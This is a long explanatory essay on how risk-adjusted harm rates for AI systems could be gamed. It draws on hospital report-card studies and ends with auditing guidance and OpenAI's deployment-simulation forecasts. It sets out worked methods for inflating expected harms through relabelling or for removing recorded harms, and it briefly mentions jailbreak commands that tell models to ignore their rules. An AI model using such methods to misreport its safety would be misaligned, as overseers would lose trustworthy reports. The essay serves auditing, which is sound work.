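# Gaming of risk adjustment in harm-rate reports for AI systems

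## What a risk-adjusted harm rate is and who controls its inputs

A risk-adjusted harm rate measures how often an AI system causes harm, adjusted for how risky its conversations were. The analyst counts the harms that occurred, estimates how many harms a reference system would have caused in the same conversations, and divides the first number by the second. The method comes from medicine. A hospital that takes very sick patients will see more deaths than one that takes mostly healthy patients, even if both give equally good care, so health authorities compare each hospital's deaths with the number they would expect for its own patients.

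Whoever supplies the expected harm figure can improve the risk-adjusted rate without preventing any harm. Hospitals and insurers have done so by recording patients as sicker than they were. Nobody has publicly confirmed a comparable case at an AI developer. The concern that it could happen there is based on the healthcare cases, what developers disclose about their own measurements, and the arithmetic of risk adjustment.

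### Why raw rates mislead

A raw harm rate is the number of harms divided by the number of conversations. It depends on how the system behaves in each kind of conversation and on its case mix, the proportions of low-risk and high-risk conversations in its traffic.

Two hospitals in the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) show how much the case mix can matter. In 2015, 3.14% of heart-bypass patients at Maimonides Medical Center died in hospital or within 30 days of surgery, against 2.11% at Buffalo General Hospital. On those figures Buffalo did better. But the state estimated, from the patients' age and illnesses, that 2.28% of the Maimonides patients and only 1.25% of the Buffalo patients would have died in the care of an average New York provider. After adjustment Maimonides stands at 2.14% and Buffalo at 2.62%, and the order reverses.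 (These rates rest on 8 deaths and 10 deaths, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so nobody should choose a hospital on this basis.)

Chatbots differ in the same way. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The share of conversations in which a user's message set off a moderation filter for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of the gap was already present in the user's opening message, before the model had replied. Opening-message rates differed about 15-fold between models after the researchers removed duplicate prompts, while rates for messages that followed a reply differed about 7-fold. So the models mainly drew different users, or different prompts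 from the same users, and this dataset cannot separate the two. The filter checked what users wrote, not whether the replies were harmful, and visitors to a testing site are unlike ordinary customers. The study is good evidence that case mix varies between models but weak evidence of how much it varies.

Case mix also changes over time within a single product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four OpenAI releases. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, although changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives its model) complicate that comparison. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a gradual rise in signs of user vulnerability among Claude conversations that users had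 chosen to rate. People may have become more willing to disclose vulnerability, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings, and it is not possible to tell which from the data.

### Observed harms, expected harms and the ratio

Observed harms (O) are the harmful outcomes that someone counted in the period. Expected harms (E) are the harms that a reference system would have produced on the same cases. To find E, the analyst gives every conversation a risk score, which is the predicted probability that the conversation ends in harm, and adds the scores up:

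E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A thousand conversations with a risk score of 0.01 contribute 10 expected harms, whatever happened in them. The O/E ratio is then the headline comparison. Above 1 the system did worse than the reference, and below 1 it did better. To turn the ratio back into a rate, the analyst multiplies it by the reference system's overall harm rate:

adjusted rate = (O / E) × reference rate

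New York computes its figures exactly so. For Buffalo, 2.11 divided by 1.25, times the statewide death rate of 1.56%, gives about 2.6%.

Risk scores can come from a statistical model that weighs many features of each case, or from strata, which are groups of cases that share one score. *Direct risk standardisation*, a 2013 methods paper, notes that the two approaches agree when the analyst fits the model to everyone's pooled data and includes all interactions between the features. Strata are easier to follow by hand.

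### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot handles 10 million conversations in a quarter, and its provider sorts them into three strata. Benign conversations carry no particular risk. Sensitive conversations touch on subjects such as medication, self-harm or weapons. Adversarial conversations are those in which the provider judges that the user is deliberately trying to obtain a harmful output.

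| Stratum | Conversations | Reference rate (harms per 100,000) | E | O | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,500,000 | 2 | 190 | 190 | 1.00 |
| Sensitive | 450,000 | 50 | 225 | 270 | 1.20 |
| Adversarial | 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 638 | 1.28 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 9.15 | 915 | 1,098 | 1.20 |

The chatbot caused 20% more harm than the reference system would have caused on this traffic. Its raw rate is 10.98 per 100,000. If the reference system had a rate of 8 per 100,000 on its own traffic, which is somewhat milder, the chatbot's adjusted rate is 1.20 × 8 = 9.6 per 100,000. Going by raw rates alone, the chatbot looks 37% worse than the reference, but part of that difference comes from its riskier users.

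Adversarial conversations make up half a percent of the traffic but 55% of the expected harms, E, so small errors in which conversations get that label have large effects on E.

The ratio can mislead even when nobody games it. In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) constructed two hospitals of 5,000 patients each that give identical care. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, against reference rates of 6% and 2%. The hospital with mostly non-urgent patients expects 140 deaths and has 190, for a ratio of 1.36. The hospital with mostly urgent patients expects 260 and has 160, for a ratio of 0.61. Both hospitals have a lower death rate than the reference for urgent patients and a higher one for non-urgent patients, so the ratio depends on which group is larger. When the researchers recalculated the ratios of 61 real Dutch hospitals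 as if each had the average share of urgent admissions, no ratio moved by more than 5.5%, and no hospital changed performance category. I would not assume the same for chatbots, whose users seem to differ far more than patients do. In the example above, doubling the benign traffic alone would lower the ratio from 1.20 to 1.17.

### Two edits that bring the ratio to 1.00

The chatbot has 183 more harms than expected, so a provider could report a ratio of 1.00 by raising E by 183 or lowering O by 183.

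Raising E takes relabelling. Each conversation that moves from sensitive to adversarial swaps a risk score of 0.0005 for one of 0.01, which adds 0.0095 to E. Dividing 183 by 0.0095 gives about 19,300 conversations. In general,

conversations to move = gap ÷ (higher score − lower score)

This is 0.19% of all traffic and about 4% of the sensitive stratum. E rises to 1,098 and the ratio falls to 1.00.

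Lowering O requires removing 183 of the recorded harms (17%) from the count, for instance by deciding that they were too mild to include.

Deleting harm records is riskier for the provider than relabelling conversations, even though the provider must relabel about 105 conversations to offset a single harm. A conversation that ended in harm may have left a complaint, a support ticket, a reviewer's note or an injured person who can be found, and an auditor with the original list could read all 1,098 cases in a few weeks. Of the 19,300 relabelled conversations, only about 12 ended in harm if they were typical of the sensitive stratum, and nobody has a reason to reopen the rest. An auditor who drew 1,000 conversations at random from the quarter's traffic would expect to find two of the relabelled ones.

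The edits also combine. Removing 60 harms and relabelling about 13,000 conversations gets to 1.00 as well, with a smaller trace in each place.

### Who sets each input

Four inputs determine the ratio. The table compares the likely division of work at an AI developer with the arrangement for heart surgery in New York. The New York column comes from the state's own account, while the AI column is largely inference about how a big developer operates.

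| Input | Affects | Who sets it at an AI developer | Who sets it in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic included | O and E | Product team, within the provider's privacy rules | State |
| Risk score | E | Safety team, which also picks the reference system | State, from facts that hospitals supply |
| Adversarial label | E | Safety team writes the definition; a model applies it | Hospitals record the equivalent risk factors; state checks a sample |
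| Harm decision | O | A model acting as grader, under the provider's policy | Hospitals report deaths in hospital; death registries supply later ones |

A regulator could take over any of these inputs at an AI developer. In OpenAI's published accounts, the provider chooses both the traffic and the grader.

**Traffic included.** Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, API and coding product traffic, conversations with attached files, and every user who had not agreed to the use of their data. They disclosed these exclusions and said their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. Nothing suggests they were trying to flatter the result, but the choice of traffic can change the ratio a lot. If the hypothetical provider left adversarial conversations out of its report, its ratio would drop from 1.20 to 1.11, and leaving out sensitive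 conversations too would lower it to 1.00.

**Risk score.** Nobody can observe the true risk of a single conversation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully on a single try, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 tries per request. Innocent rewording could shift the probability for a request by several orders of magnitude. An auditor can therefore check scores only as averages over many conversations, which leaves whoever fits them room to set them too high. Scores a fifth too high across the board would also bring the example to 1.00.

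**Adversarial label.** Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors over the same 1.5 million user messages: a list of hostile phrases and jailbreak commands (attempts to override a model's rules), and the moderation filter's harassment and hate categories. The two detectors had a kappa of 0.12, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they agreed perfectly. The phrase list caught commands to ignore all rules, which contain nothing toxic, while the filter caught politely worded requests for racist jokes. A safety team that replaced one detector with the other could drastically change which messages fall in its adversarial stratum, even if it wasn't considering the ratio.

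**Harm decision.** OpenAI's study used its own GPT-5 model as grader, with instructions fixed before the researchers looked at the outcomes. Providers also settle the doubtful cases. After GPT-5.5 scored poorly on hateful content in one evaluation, OpenAI concluded that the failures came from requests to translate offensive text, which did not break its policies. That may well be right, but OpenAI was deciding what counts toward O for its own model.

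In New York, hospitals supply about 40 risk factors per patient, and the state decides how much each one counts. The state also reviews a sample of medical records and orders corrections where it finds significant errors. The New York State Department of Health still warns that differences in how hospitals code risk factors can distort the adjusted rates.

### What counts as gaming

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes how an online platform can improve its score on a safety metric once a regulator accepts that metric as evidence of compliance. The platform can change what the auditors measure or how it labels content, while people's exposure to harmful material stays the same. The paper's proofs and simulations cover recommendation systems and a narrow set of manipulations, but the idea also applies to harm-rate reports for AI systems.

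Gaming a harm rate means changing the traffic included, the risk scores, the labels or the harm decisions in a way that improves the ratio and makes the report less accurate, without changing the harm to people. This definition leaves out intent because an auditor can rarely prove it and can correct the figure without doing so, though intent matters for penalties.

Honest changes in recording can move the ratio just as far. Suppose the 19,300 relabelled conversations did come from users seeking harmful outputs, and an older detector had missed them. The ratio still falls to 1.00 with no change in harm, but the record is now more accurate. The new ratio may mislead, however. If the reference rate of 1,000 per 100,000 came from conversations that the older detector picked out, it is probably too high for the milder ones that a broader detector adds. The reference rate needs to come from conversations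 labelled by the same rule. Shine (2012), in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality*, makes a similar distinction for hospitals. Many fail to record illnesses their patients have, so better notes raise E legitimately. Others record a complication they caused as pre-existing, which raises E and hides the failure.

Raters can also disagree in good faith about what counts as harm. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical language models, two raters agreed on whether there was harm in 82.8% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. Most of the disputes concerned garbled or evasive replies in Hausa to someone describing an emergency. One rater looked for harmful content and found none, while the other counted the failure to give urgent advice as harm. An honest report could use either definition, but O would differ between them.

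Real improvement means fewer harms in the same kinds of conversation. If the hypothetical chatbot got better at refusing and caused 183 fewer adversarial harms, O would be 915 and the ratio 1.00, the same ratio that the deletion produces. Distinguishing the two requires examining the individual cases.

Turning risky users away is harder to classify. If the provider blocked half of its adversarial users, the raw rate would fall from 10.98 to 7.81 per 100,000, but O/E would fall only to 1.17, because E would fall too. Risk adjustment removes most of the reward. Shine argues that avoiding very ill patients may lower a hospital's ratio more effectively than better care, since each death adds one to O and less than one to E. But very ill patients who survive add only to E. If the scores are right, the two effects cancel on average, and avoidance helps only where the scores understate the risk.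 New York faced this problem with patients in cardiogenic shock, whose blood pressure has collapsed and whose risk the state's data cannot always capture. It left 610 of them out of the public reports for 2013 to 2015 so that surgeons could accept such patients without worrying about their reported results.

Blocking users is not gaming under the definition above as long as the report stays accurate, but whether it is good depends on who is blocked. A provider probably reduces harm by blocking people who are trying to build weapons. If it blocks people who ask about an overdose, the harm still happens, but outside the service its report covers.

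### What could hang on the figure

Release decisions are the use closest to existing practice. Williams and colleagues write that estimates like theirs can inform whether to release a model. OpenAI judged a forecast rise in one category of disallowed content against its own "safety bar" in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report for that model. Regulation may be the next use. Burnat and Davidson point to the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, under which regulators increasingly treat such metrics as evidence of compliance.

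Other uses of the ratio for AI are conjecture. A company might set its safety team a target for the ratio, and the same team would then write the adversarial label. A customer might write a maximum ratio into a contract. In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, a developer might cite a ratio below 1 as proof that a new model is no worse than the last.

Medicine has already tied payments to risk-adjusted rates. Shine described a plan by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to withhold part of each hospital's payments and redistribute the money according to quality scores. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) in three groups of diagnoses was due to be added to those scores in 2014. A hospital could lose the full amount withheld or receive more than twice that amount.

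## What happened when hospitals were judged on risk-adjusted outcomes

Hospitals have worked under risk-adjusted reporting for more than three decades. Researchers have studied its effects on record-keeping, the choice of patients and deaths, with much of the work focused on New York's heart-surgery programme. The evidence is mixed. In New York, recorded risk rose sharply and some surgeons turned patients away, but deaths also fell. In England, mortality fell after hospitals received mortality alerts, and the changes they made to their data could not account for the fall. In Norway, higher prices had little effect on coding once a researcher accounted for differences in patients. A German study of inaccurate coding found that missing cases distorted comparisons between hospitals far more than poorly recorded risk factors did.

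### The New York report cards

New York was the first US state to require public reporting of heart-surgery results. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, date the requirement to 1989, after administrative data revealed large differences in results between providers. The state published each hospital's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery. It released figures for individual surgeons only after the newspaper Newsday sued for them. McLean traces the modern era of government report cards to the settlement of that lawsuit.

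*Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study in which an average-sized hospital lost about 10% of its bypass operations after being flagged for high mortality. The entire decline was among healthier patients. According to the medical news site MDedge, Jha and Epstein (2006) found that 20% of surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped performing bypass surgery after a report card, compared with 5% of other surgeons.

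The published rates improved quickly. Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues (2016) reviewed 27 studies of public reporting in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, which gives the actual and adjusted rates in the table. The last row is calculated from those rates.

| Heart-bypass deaths in New York | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual mortality | 3.52% | 2.78% | −21% |
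| Risk-adjusted mortality | 4.17% | 2.45% | −41% |
| Expected mortality, as a multiple of the four-year statewide rate | 0.84 | 1.13 | +34% |

The state's analysts pooled the four years, so they multiplied every ratio of observed to expected deaths by the same statewide rate. Dividing each year's actual mortality rate by its adjusted rate therefore shows how expected mortality changed. On paper, the average patient was a third more likely to die in 1992 than in 1989.

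If expected mortality had stayed at its 1989 level, the adjusted rate in 1992 would have been 3.29% (4.17 × 2.78 ÷ 3.52), a fall of 0.88 percentage points instead of 1.72. About half of the reported improvement came from a lower death rate and the rest from higher recorded risk.

Hannan and colleagues, who published the results in 1994, took the extra risk to be real. Green and Wintfeld argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995 that part of the fall in adjusted mortality came from hospitals recording risk factors more fully. By the arithmetic above, fuller recording could explain at most about half of the fall, unless patients were getting healthier, which may have happened if surgeons were turning away the sickest.

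Even honest additions to the record make the comparison over time misleading. If the 1989 forms omitted illnesses, the model underestimated those patients' risk, so that year's adjusted rate of 4.17% was too high and every later year looked better by comparison.

Unadjusted mortality is the best check on this kind of gaming, because hospitals cannot lower it by recording more risk factors. Peterson and colleagues at Duke University used national Medicare data to compare New York with the rest of the United States between 1987 and 1992. Among older bypass patients, unadjusted mortality within 30 days fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide. Unless New York hospitals had shifted towards lower-risk patients, their improvement was not just a change in how they recorded risk.

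Publication may not have caused the improvement. *Cardiac surgery report cards*, a review of the field, notes that hospitals were building internal quality programmes in the same years and that mortality was also falling in states that had no monitoring. In Ontario, whose results Campanella and colleagues include, adjusted mortality fell by 29% after hospitals began receiving their own results in confidence, but did not fall further once the results became public.

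In New York, the hospitals with the highest risk-adjusted mortality improved most. Hannan's team sorted hospitals into three groups, and adjusted mortality fell from 7.12% to 2.77% in the worst group and from 2.72% to 2.19% in the best. Some of that gap would have closed without any change in care, because some hospitals that look worst in one period were merely unlucky.

### Surgeons who turned patients away

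Burack and colleagues surveyed New York's heart surgeons in 1997. Forty percent said gaming with risk factors was the aspect of the reports that most needed improvement, and 62% reported refusing a high-risk patient in the past year.

The survey measured how common surgeons believed gaming to be, so it cannot show how much occurred. The refusal figure is more reliable because surgeons were describing their own conduct, and people rarely exaggerate such conduct. But refusing one patient in a year can mean very little, because the patient may have gone to a more experienced surgeon in the next town or been too frail for anyone to operate on.

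Defenders of the programme replied with data on access. Peterson's team reasoned that if New York surgeons were refusing risky patients, more of those patients would travel elsewhere. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, a news report on the study, reports that the share of older New Yorkers who had bypass surgery outside the state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Hannan's team also found no substantial change in the number of operations that each group of hospitals performed. Neither finding settles whether surgeons refused risky patients, because some refused patients would have had no surgery at all and so would not appear in out-of-state figures, and the number of operations can stay steady while the mix of patients changes.

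Other comparisons suggest that doctors chose healthier patients when results were published. Moscucci and colleagues compared angioplasty (opening a blocked artery from inside with a catheter) in New York, which published results, with Michigan, which did not. In New York 0.83% of patients died in hospital, compared with 1.54% in Michigan. The difference vanished after adjustment for patients' other illnesses (odds ratio 1.05). New York's doctors had treated healthier patients, perhaps because publication made them more selective, though the two states may already have differed. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* describes a study that found that doctors and hospitals avoided all types of heart procedure for sicker patients after report cards were introduced. Those patients went on to have more heart failure and more repeat heart attacks.

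The most convincing evidence comes from New York, which in 2006 stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock in its published angioplasty results. McCabe and colleagues found that angioplasty for heart-attack patients in shock then increased significantly, according to the trade publication Cardiovascular Business. Neither the patients nor the doctors' skills had changed, so doctors' fear of the published figures had probably been keeping some patients from treatment. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* provides weaker evidence from a comparison between states, in which patients in cardiogenic shock received mechanical heart support less often where results were public.

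British trainees interviewed for *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* agreed that surgeons are reluctant to operate on the sickest patients, but two of them thought this caution had also stopped inexperienced surgeons from making reckless decisions.

### Palliative-care codes in England

The hospital standardised mortality ratio is O/E for deaths in hospital, usually multiplied by 100. England's version adjusted for whether a patient's record carried a code for palliative care, which aims to comfort a dying patient rather than cure the disease. The code greatly raises a patient's predicted risk of death, so each use of it raises E and lowers the ratio.

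Suppose a hospital has 1,100 deaths against 1,000 expected, a ratio of 110, and the code raises a typical patient's risk score from 0.20 to 0.60 (both scores are invented). The hospital needs 100 more expected deaths to reach a ratio of 100. Each newly coded patient adds 0.40, so it has to code 250 more patients, a number equal to less than a quarter of its deaths. That is 2.5 patients to offset each excess death, whereas the chatbot provider in the earlier example had to relabel about 105 conversations to offset one harm.

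Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, describe a "drastic increase" between 2006 and 2013 in the percentage of deaths that hospitals recorded under palliative care. They draw on a 2015 report by the health-data company Dr Foster and interpret the rise as hospitals adjusting their ratios. They give no percentages, and the rise alone doesn't establish the motive. Hospitals may have offered palliative care to more dying patients, or coders may have begun to record care that doctors were already giving. To separate these explanations, someone would have to check coded patients' notes for the care they received.

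An accurate palliative-care code can still distort the ratio. Doctors turn to palliative care when they judge that a patient is dying, and sometimes the patient is dying because treatment went wrong. The hospital's own failure then raises its expected deaths (E). Age doesn't have this problem because the hospital can't change it. Any AI risk label that a provider assigns after seeing how the conversation ended would have the same problem as the palliative-care code.

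If most hospitals code more diagnoses, the advantage fades once analysts refit the model to recent data. A code that hospitals use more often now covers patients who are less ill on average, so the model gives it less weight. This puts hospitals that kept coding carefully at a disadvantage and pressures them to code more too.

Qiu's team also looked for another form of gaming in the United States. A hospital judged on deaths within 30 days of surgery could keep a dying patient on life support until day 31. The researchers examined 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 hospitals and compared deaths on days 26 to 30 with deaths on days 31 to 35. No hospital showed a significant increase, but the test probably could not have detected one. If it compared five daily rates with five others, as their description suggests, its smallest possible p-value is about 0.008, and the researchers required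 0.00029. Their survival curve for all hospitals together is better evidence, and it has no visible drop around day 30. Hua and colleagues, who studied bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, found no jump in deaths either.

### Recoding after English mortality alerts

Since 2007, Imperial College London has run a second English system, which lets researchers see directly how hospitals respond when told that their figures are bad. Every month its analysts compare deaths with predicted deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). They keep a running total of the difference and write to the trust and the regulator when it crosses a threshold. The variables listed for the risk model include age, sex, other illnesses and deprivation, but not palliative care.

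Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, followed 172 alerts that the team sent to 93 trusts for 2011 to 2013. The relative risk of death (O/E) fell by an average of 61% over the nine months after an alert. They checked the records behind the heart-attack and sepsis alerts and found that most of the trusts that received them had changed their data afterwards.

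Gaming through recoding cannot explain the 61% fall in the ratio. After the trusts recoded, observed and expected deaths both fell, and relative risk rose by 1% to 5%. The drop in both counts suggests that trusts had moved some patients out of the diagnosis group, perhaps because the original diagnosis was wrong.

The monthly averages for all 172 alerts point the same way.

| Period | Observed deaths per month | Expected deaths per month | O/E |
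|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the year before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Quarter ending with the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Quarter after the alert | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Last two months of follow-up, almost two years later | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.06 |

The ratio of observed to expected deaths changed mainly because observed deaths changed, and within a quarter it was back to its level of a year earlier. Expected deaths hardly changed, though they would have risen if trusts had been inflating their risk scores.

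Better care isn't the obvious explanation either, because the letter typically arrived about three months after a trust crossed the threshold, when most of the fall had already happened. Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone could have produced 49 of the 255 alerts in the period, or about a fifth. A trust that triggers an alert through bad luck will usually do better the next quarter, an effect called regression to the mean. Some trusts may also have been watching their own figures and acted before the letter came. An auditor who sees a harm rate fall after a relabelling exercise should likewise work out how much of the fall the relabelling could have caused before blaming it.

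### Price and coding in Norway

Payment gives a hospital a more direct reason to upcode than a published ranking does, and it has given private insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme the same reason. In Norway, activity-based funding sorts similar cases into groups and pays hospitals a set price per case in each group. Some groups come in pairs, one for uncomplicated patients and a higher-paid one for complicated patients. A single extra diagnosis can move a patient into the higher-paid group.

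Anthun (2021), in *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, analysed about 5.5 million hospital stays in such pairs from 1999 to 2012. The share recorded as complicated rose from 27.9% in 1999 to 44.0% in 2006, then fell slightly to 42.5%. If price caused the rise, pairs with a bigger price difference should have more patients coded as complicated.

Hospitals used complicated codes more often when the price weight was higher, but most of the effect disappeared once Anthun accounted for patient characteristics. With price as the only variable, the odds ratio for a complicated code was 1.39 per extra point of price weight. It was 1.15 with age, sex, length of stay, type of admission and similar factors included, and 1.05 in the data for 2008 to 2012 with deaths and readmissions added. For a group in which 42% of patients are coded as complicated, these ratios correspond to shares of about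 50%, 45% and 43% after one more point of price weight.

This is good evidence that Norwegian hospitals did not specifically favor the best-paid codes, but weaker evidence about what caused the rise from 27.9% to 44.0%. Hospitals that coded every complication more eagerly, whatever its price, would have produced the same rise without a strong link to price. Anthun considers this possibility and suggests that hospitals adapted to the funding system once, in its early years, and then had little scope left for upcoding. More complete coding of real complications would look much the same. Norwegian hospitals are also mostly public and owned by their funder, so the finding may not apply to companies that keep what they gain.

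### Which errors matter most: the German sepsis study

All these cases involve errors about how risky a patient was. The German study compares that kind of error with errors about which patients belong in the measure.

*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared the codes that ten German hospitals had submitted for payment with the findings of trained physicians, who read the charts of 10,334 patients to determine which of them had sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to an infection). The codes missed about two thirds of the severe cases. One hospital coded 10.7% of its cases and another 58.5%. Other illnesses were also undercoded, and the typical risk factor appeared in the codes for only about half the patients who had it.

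The researchers then calculated each hospital's risk-adjusted sepsis mortality three times.

| Sepsis cases | Risk factors | Correlation with the true hospital results |
|---|---|---|
| From the charts | From the charts | 1 (the reference) |
| From the charts | From the codes | 0.91 |
| From the codes | From the codes | 0.09 |

When the right patients were included, flawed coded risk factors did little damage to the comparison between hospitals, even though they predicted individual patients' risk poorly, with a correlation of only 0.54 with the chart-based predictions. Errors in individual scores partly cancel when added up over a whole hospital. The first two calculations also used the same observed deaths, which raises the correlation between their hospital-level results.

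When the wrong set of patients was counted as having sepsis, hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates were almost unrelated to their true ones. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 sepsis patients equally well. In each, 400 are severe cases, of whom half die, and 600 are milder cases, of whom 15% die, so 29% die overall. The first hospital codes 360 of the severe cases and 240 of the milder ones, and its recorded death rate is 36%. The second codes 100 severe cases and no milder ones, and its recorded rate is 50%. A good risk model could correct for this if it included how severe each patient's sepsis was. The German model used patients' age, sex, type of admission and other illnesses, none of which measures how far the sepsis had progressed.

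Among patients whom hospitals had coded with severe sepsis, 41.9% died, compared with 27.8% of all patients who had it. A hospital that starts to recognise milder cases will therefore appear to improve even if its care stays the same. Schwarzkopf and colleagues suspect that this has happened in several countries where reported sepsis cases have risen and mortality has fallen.

Sepsis codes can be missing without any gaming. In half of severe cases, doctors never wrote sepsis in the medical record, and coders rarely add a diagnosis that no doctor has written down. Even when doctors did record it, the code was missing in 38% of cases. The researchers think this is probably because a sepsis code often brings a German hospital no extra money.

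The correlations of 0.91 and 0.09 come from ten hospitals. The standard formula gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.66 to 0.98 for the first and −0.57 to 0.68 for the second. The difference between them is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The study also tested only honest errors, which cancel out because they fall in both directions and affect every hospital to a similar degree. When an organisation inflates its risk scores on purpose, the errors all fall in one direction and add up, as the third of extra expected mortality in New York might have done. The German result is therefore a reason for an auditor to check first which cases a report counts, but not a reason to trust the risk scores of a reporter who stands to gain from them.

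### What carries over to AI reports

No AI developer appears in any of these studies, so what follows is inference from one field to another.

AI developers, like hospitals, record the risk of their own cases and benefit when the adjusted figure looks good. New York's experience suggests that recorded risk will rise once an adjusted harm rate starts to matter, whether or not anyone cheats. A developer that begins publishing such a rate will probably get better at detecting adversarial traffic, because it now has a reason to. The first years of published rates will therefore tend to show an improvement that comes partly from labelling. Before accepting the trend, an auditor should ask for the earlier traffic to be relabelled under the newer rule.

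The German problem also arises with AI systems, where it is probably worse. Two equally safe systems will have very different reported harm rates if one's grader catches 60% of harmful outputs and the other's catches 10%. Risk adjustment cannot correct this, because it changes only the expected number of harms (E), and the uncaught harms are missing from the observed number (O).

The biggest difference between the settings is that deaths are easier to measure objectively than harmful AI outputs. Leivaditis and colleagues describe mortality as one of the most objective measures in surgery, because it is clearly defined and easy to count. A surgeon can turn a patient away or record an extra illness, but cannot have a dead patient recorded as alive, so Peterson's team could check New York's improvement against unadjusted deaths. AI harm rates can't be checked this way, because a person or a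 model has to judge whether each output was harmful, and the two raters of medical chatbots in the first section agreed little better than chance would predict. The unadjusted rate depends on those judgements as much as the adjusted one does.

Relabelling is also much easier for an AI developer than for a hospital. Clinicians have to add risk factors one patient at a time, to records that colleagues will use for treatment. A developer can relabel millions of conversations in an afternoon by changing a detector's threshold, and no colleague relies on the old labels.

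Chat logs are easier to audit than hospital charts in one respect. The German physicians took more than two years to review their charts and had to reconstruct each illness from notes that often omitted it. A chat log contains everything the user and the system wrote, so if the developer has kept the logs and lets an outsider read them, a reviewer can judge the same case that the original labeller saw.

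## Finding out what a published harm rate counts and leaves out

Before testing any risk score or label, an auditor should find out what the published figure measures, because errors about which cases count can outweigh errors in the risk scores, as they did in the German sepsis study. The auditor should write down six facts: the unit (a single model reply, a conversation or a user), the traffic the developer included, the harm categories, the grader and its version, whether safeguards were on, and what has changed since the last report.

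The GPT-5.6 system card, from July 2026, is a good document to practise on because OpenAI explains much of its method there. OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 production turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was its flagship model, would violate its harassment policy. This rate is a forecast, not a count, and has no risk adjustment. The auditor's notes on it would look like this.

| Fact | What OpenAI states about the 8.6 figure |
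|---|---|
| Unit | Turns (the model's replies) |
| Traffic | Past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models; no multimodal conversations (those with images, for example) |
| Harm category | Replies that violate the harassment policy |
| Grader | An automatic one; the forecasting section names no model or version |
| Safeguards | The rate covers "model-level outputs", which apparently means replies before any separate filter acts on them |
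| Changes | A new simulation pipeline, so earlier estimates are not comparable |

OpenAI discloses these choices, and none of them is evidence of gaming, but each could change the rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

### How OpenAI produces the forecast

Deployment simulation replays past conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, describe five steps.

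1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the list of categories and a grader prompt for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
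5. After release, they run the same graders over real traffic and compare the two rates.

If the grader flagged 43 replies out of 500,000, for instance, the forecast would be 8.6 per 100,000.

The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it misses what users do next. For example, someone who wants a harmful answer may rephrase the request five times after a refusal. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. But that finding is about the estimates in general, and it may not hold for persistent attackers, who make up a small part of the traffic.

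Simulated deployment also can't measure very rare harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, gives a limit of about one case in 200,000 messages. Harassment, at roughly one in 11,600, is well above that rate. A harm that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

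### How well the forecasts held

Williams and colleagues checked the method most carefully on GPT-5.4, using 20 categories of misbehaviour and about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. They registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome. They later found two errors in the figures they were comparing their method with, both of which had favoured their method, and they corrected and reported them.

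They tested the forecasts against two simpler methods. One assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The other started from scores on hard test prompts and converted them into production rates using data from three earlier models. OpenAI takes these prompts from production conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. The table gives the one-sided p-values from tests of whether simulation forecast better.

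| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rate | Against hard-prompt scores |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
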